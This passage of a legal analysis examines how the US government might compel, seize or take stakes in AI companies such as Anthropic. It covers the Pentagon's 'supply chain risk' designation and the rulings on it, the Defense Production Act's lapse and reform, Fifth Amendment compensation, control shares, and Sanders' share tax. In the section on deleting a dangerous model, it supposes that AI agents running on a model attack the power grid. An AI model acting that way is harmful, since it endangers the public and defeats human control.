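Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" instead of forcing it to sell. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that this essentially barred the company from federal contracts. A June 6 memorandum then required the government to end AI programs that contained unauthorized company restrictions. The designation was hard to reconcile with the earlier threat to use the DPA, because the DPA is for things that national defense needs and Hegseth was now treating Anthropic's technology as a danger to it.

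The courts split over the designation. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

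Neither ruling interpreted the DPA, but both could matter in a dispute about it. A company that received a DPA order after a public quarrel with the Pentagon could cite the August ruling to argue that the order was punishment. The government could cite the September ruling to explain why it needed its own copy of a model, beyond the developer's reach.

### The tariff ruling and vague statutes

Four days before Hegseth's ultimatum, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize Trump's tariffs. The act, which Carter used to freeze Iranian assets, lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs.

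Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine in the tariff ruling, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Under the doctrine, courts are skeptical when the executive branch claims vast authority from ambiguous wording. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson voted against the tariffs on an ordinary reading of the statute, so Rozenshtein's description of the ruling as an application of the doctrine overstates the agreement among the justices. The doctrine remains binding because earlier majorities adopted it, as in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). But an AI company could not count on five votes for using it against a national security order, and would be safer arguing from the DPA's own words.

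The government can reply that the emergency powers act did not mention tariffs, whereas the DPA is meant for directing private production and expressly lets the president require companies to accept orders and allocate their services. This reply is convincing for a priority order and reasonably strong for access to an existing model without usage limits. It is much weaker for forced retraining, because the dispute there is whether Congress granted that power at all. A president who tried to treat model weights as "articles" under section 18 would face the same difficulty.

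### Will the DPA still be in force?

As of December 5, 2026, the DPA is due to expire in six days. Section 2004 of the stopgap funding bill that Congress passed in September moved the act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. There was still no replacement at the end of November, when *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported talk of another stopgap lasting until February or March. Extending agencies' funding would not by itself extend the DPA, because the expiry date is in the act itself. A new stopgap would have to change that date again.

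A lapse would not be unusual. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two recent lapses, one of ten months in 1990–91 and one in October and November 2025. During a lapse, the president would lose his Title I powers over AI companies, which are the government's best means of directing them, though a 1975 law preserves a separate Title I power over domestic energy supplies. The government would keep its powers to take possession of a company under section 18, section 4882 and section 706, which have no expiry date but are old and poorly suited to AI companies.

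A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the DPA until September 30, 2031, and narrow it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president could use Title I only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster, or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate companion as of mid-August. The new limit may be weaker than it looks, since the president decides when to declare a national emergency. Still, it would have forced Hegseth to connect his demand to a declared emergency, and a disagreement over contract terms is not obviously an emergency.

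Trump has argued that no new law is necessary. In September 2026, after technology leaders had called for regulation, he said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). He also claimed that the DPA and existing national security laws let the government rein in AI threats, but experts warned that nobody had tested these laws on the most advanced models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

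Trump's claim is more plausible for obtaining AI than for restraining it. If the military wants more access to a model, Title I of the DPA is a natural tool. To stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, the president would have to restrict supply under a statute meant to increase it. He might manage this indirectly by allocating scarce chips away from a training run. A general system of government review would be harder to defend. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the DPA is unlikely to be a stable basis for one, and that courts would probably reject the stretched readings of the Communications Act and the emergency powers act that the alternatives would require.

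## What the government can take and what it must pay

If Congress authorized the seizure of an AI company, the Fifth Amendment would allow it but require the government to pay. Taking the whole of a company the size of Anthropic would cost more than a trillion dollars. The government might owe far less if it took only the shares that carry control, and perhaps nothing if it destroyed a dangerous model in an emergency.

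### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for property it takes and lets it take property only for "public use". The public-use requirement is a weak limit, and military need would easily meet it. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city condemn people's homes for a private development because economic growth was a public purpose.

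If the government appropriates property, it has to pay, even for a small piece. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable box on her roof. The government usually owes nothing when it regulates property. Courts judge most regulation by the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal lost its claim to build an office tower on top of the station. The law student Micah Musser (2026) lists the test's three factors in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*: how much value the property lost, whether the rule upset reasonable investment expectations, and whether it resembled a classic taking. A rule that leaves property with no economic use is a taking regardless of these factors, but judges disagree on whether this applies to anything except land.

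Shutting a business down can therefore cost the government less than running it. In 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close. The owners sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court denied them compensation in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), largely because the government had never taken possession of the mines. On this reasoning, the government might owe nothing for ordering a company to switch off a model for a few months, but it would have to pay if it ordered the company to hand the model over. Refusing compensation would be harder to defend if the government permanently banned a company's only product.

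### What an AI company owns

Data centers are the simplest case, because buildings and chips are ordinary property. But an AI company might not own the ones it uses. Anthropic has committed to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure through leases and other deals (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). If the government took that capacity, much of the compensation would go to the landlords and cloud companies.

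The AI company might get nothing for losing its supply of computing power. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price when the government requisitioned the mill's entire output. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the buyer nothing, because it had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract. A contract for cloud computing looks more like Omnia's contract than like a lease of a building, which is property and would give the tenant a claim.

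Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the government and its contractors can use a patented invention or a copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The owner cannot get an injunction but can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". The statute covers the code that a company's engineers write. It probably does not cover model weights, which, as Musser explains, come from a mathematical process and lack the human author that copyright requires.

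AI companies protect model weights as trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to get its pesticides registered, and the agency wanted to use the data when it approved competitors' products. The Court said the agency owed compensation for using data that Monsanto had submitted while the law guaranteed secrecy, but not for data submitted without that guarantee.

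The government could not use that exception if it took weights by force. But Congress could require companies to deposit their weights to get a license, and make no promise to keep them secret. Legal scholars disagree on whether such a condition would defeat a claim for compensation, because the government generally may not make people give up a constitutional right to get a benefit.

Nobody knows what the government would owe for copying weights and leaving the original with the company. If the government published the weights, they would no longer be secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have exposed tobacco companies' formulas in this way. If the government kept its copy secret, the company could still sell access to everyone else. The company would have lost one large customer and some control over who could see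 the model, so a court would probably award something like a license fee.

Employees are not property, so the government cannot take them, and the statutes that let it seize plants or place compulsory orders do not stop people from resigning. Losing them would reduce the value of what the government seizes, because newer models overtake a leading model within months. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. They would bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied "go elsewhere". That could work after an industry-wide collapse, which is roughly what they have in mind. But if rival companies were still paying far more, the government could lose many of the people who make the models valuable.

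### How courts set the price

Courts measure a property's market value on the date of the taking. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court described market value as "what a willing buyer would pay in cash to a willing seller". Three rules from the 1940s and early 1950s show how courts would apply this standard to a business.

The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine for five months in 1943, flew the flag over it and put up signs reading "United States Property!" In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a taking, even though company officials had kept running the mine. They split five to four on compensation for its operating losses. The mine had lost $36,128.96, and the lower court had awarded only $2,241.26, mostly for a wage increase that the War Labor Board had recommended.

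Black and three colleagues thought that a government running a business must bear its losses, as any owner would. Reed supplied the fifth vote but would have charged the government only for losses it had caused. Courts usually follow the narrower ground in a split like this. The difference could be large for an AI company that is already losing money. Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules and has committed to spending $70 billion on computing and infrastructure in the next twelve months, according to Ortutay.

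**Lost customers.** The Army took over a family laundry in Omaha in November 1942, kept most of its 180 employees and washed soldiers' clothes there until March 1946. With no other plant, the company had to stop serving its customers. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year plus $45,776.03 for damage to the plant and machinery. A five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the government also had to pay for the temporary loss of the customer base, if the company could prove what a buyer would have paid for it.

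Permanent takings follow a different rule. If the government takes only the building, it normally owes nothing for the customers the owner loses, because the owner can move the business. This holds even if the owner has nowhere to move, which would hurt an AI company during a chip shortage. But if the government intends to run the business itself, it must pay for the business as a going concern.

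In *Kimball*, Frankfurter also wrote that the value added by good management can carry over to a new owner, but that it fades unless the new managers are equally skilled. A government that took only an AI company's servers and weights could argue for a discount, since no buyer would pay full price for them without the researchers. If it took the shares, it would have to pay a market price based on the researchers staying, and it would bear the loss if they left.

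The government does not have to pay for an increase in value that its own demand caused. In *Miller*, it wanted land in California for a railroad it was moving to make way for a dam, and the owners could not charge for any increase in value caused by the project. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Cors* (1949) to a steam tug that the government requisitioned in wartime, when its need for vessels was driving up prices. Justice Douglas called the extra amount a "hold-up value". If investors had bid up an AI company because they expected the Pentagon to need its models urgently, the government could ask a court to subtract that increase. It could not subtract a general rise in AI shares, and the deduction would be small for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

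The date of the taking could matter much more. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Buying the company at the opening price would have cost about $500 billion more than at the offer price.

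### Deleting a dangerous model

On December 31, 1941, as Japanese troops entered Manila, US Army engineers blew up the oil companies' terminals. The Army had written to the companies a few days earlier that it was requisitioning the terminals. After the war, the government paid for the fuel and transport equipment it had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), seven Supreme Court justices agreed that it owed nothing more, because the Army had destroyed the terminals to keep them from the enemy and had not taken them for its own use. Chief Justice Vinson compared this to pulling down houses to stop a fire. He also cited a case in which American soldiers in Cuba had destroyed a factory because they thought it harbored a contagious disease.

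If officials deleted a model's weights because agents running on them were attacking the power grid, or because foreign spies were about to steal them, the case would be close to *Caltex*, and the company would probably get no compensation. The government's position may be even stronger in the power grid example than it was in *Caltex*. Douglas, who dissented, wanted to pay the oil companies partly because their property was not a public nuisance, and a model that is attacking the grid arguably is one.

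The government's position would be weaker if the danger were months away or if switching the model off would have been enough. It would be weaker still if officials deleted the company's weights but kept a copy, because they would then have appropriated the model for later use. In *Caltex*, the Court said the Army had not done this. No court has applied the case to software.

### Buying only the control shares

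In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Keith Porcaro (2026) imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost the government $200 million. Taking 51 percent would cost $102 million and still let it choose the board. The remaining shareholders might sue, but they would have a weak case if the government kept the business running much as before.

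Many technology companies separate votes from profits, so control could cost less than that. In the structure Anthropic planned for its public offering, a Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission, appoint a majority of the directors. A Class F share, held by a company the founders own, carries 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share has any claim on the company's economic value. A government that bought every ordinary share would still be outvoted, so the 51 percent method would fail at Anthropic. Taking just the two control shares would give the government the whole board and a majority of the votes.

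Porcaro thinks the price of those two shares would be above zero but might be "well south of" the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then seeking. He concedes that shareholders would sue, engineers could leave and the market would react. A court might also be skeptical of such an unusual seizure, and he does not predict what it would award.

The older cases give him more support than he claims. Under *Miller*, the government does not have to pay for the harm a taking does to separate property nearby, and ordinary shareholders would still have their shares. It also does not have to pay for any special value the property it takes has to the government. The best argument against him is that the government may not chop an owner's property "into bits", take the piece it wants and pay only for that, a rule from a case Frankfurter quoted in *Kimball*. But this rule protects an owner left with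 a useless remainder, and the control shares and the ordinary shares have different owners.

The founders and the trust would have a better argument. When property is rarely sold, courts can look at other evidence of its worth, and a rival company might pay a great deal to control Anthropic even without a share of the profits. So the price would probably be far below $1.5 trillion, but not cheap. The bigger obstacle is that the government would need a new law, because the statutes that let it take possession of plants and communications facilities do not mention shares.

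### Why the bill leads back to Congress

The Constitution forbids the government from spending money that Congress has not appropriated. Justice Douglas relied on this in the steel case when he argued that only Congress could authorize a seizure. The rule is a stronger practical limit for AI companies than it was for steel mills, because no agency has $1.5 trillion available to pay compensation.

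A president could try to avoid asking Congress for the money by seizing first and leaving the owners to sue. The Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation, pays court judgments against the United States, so the payment would not need a new vote. But the owners might wait years for it, and Congress could restrict the fund in the meantime. Judges would also want clear evidence that Congress had accepted a liability of that size. Control shares would weaken this limit because they would cost less, so a president would need less money from Congress.

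### A tax payable in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a way for the government to get half of the largest AI companies without paying. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on their stock, payable in shares. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a public fund would hold the shares and give Americans votes, board seats and dividends. Sanders argues that the companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment.

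The law professor Ilya Somin, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, replies that this is a taking without compensation. Shares are private property, and taking half of something is still a taking, as the cable box case shows. In his view, calling it a tax doesn't change that, because the government could then call taking half of anyone's house a tax too. He adds that the plan aims to give the government control, which an ordinary tax does not.

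The best reply is that taxes are not takings, as the Supreme Court has said plainly in cases such as *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). Courts have almost never struck down a federal tax for being too high. If Congress could demand cash equal to half of a company's value, the owners would be no worse off handing over shares worth the same amount. Somin himself accepts that the line between a tax and a taking can be fuzzy.

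Somin still has the better argument against the plan as Sanders described it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court found a taking when the government required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, although it could have limited their sales instead. A demand for only voting shares looks much the same. Congress could improve the plan's chances in court by letting companies pay in cash instead of shares, but the government might then get no control. The government would also have to show that the tax was not a "direct" tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

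### Stakes that companies agree to

A company that sells shares to the government voluntarily has no takings claim. In August 2025, the government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. *The Shareholder President*, an article in the Illinois Law Review, calls the deal unprecedented because there was no emergency, no authorizing statute and no plan to sell the shares. In the 2008 financial crisis, Congress authorized most of the government's investments, released the money in stages and set up bodies to oversee it.

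The government held stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). Trump said in June that it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already been suggesting something similar to officials. Such deals avoid the trillion-dollar compensation, but a company might agree only because it fears losing contracts or facing new regulation. Somin thinks such pressure could also be challenged in court, though it is less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation.

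The leading case on a government stake obtained under pressure involves the insurer AIG. In September 2008, AIG was days from bankruptcy, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered it an $85 billion loan in exchange for 79.9 percent of its equity. AIG's directors accepted, with one dissent. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued for more than $20 billion. The trial court ruled that the Federal Reserve Act did not allow the government to demand equity for a loan, but it awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. The government later sold its shares for a gain of at least $17.6 billion.

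In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit threw out the ruling that the government's stake in AIG was illegal, without deciding whether the stake was legal. The court held that any claim over the stake belonged to AIG, so its shareholders could not sue on their own behalf. AIG's board had already refused to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

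Law & Liberty's *From Kelo to Starr* objected that this approach lets the government unlawfully strip shareholders of control as long as it does not seize their shares. That fairly describes the risk for investors in an AI company. If the company were pressured into issuing the government a controlling stake, the directors who agreed to it would usually decide whether to sue, and the government might soon be choosing their successors.
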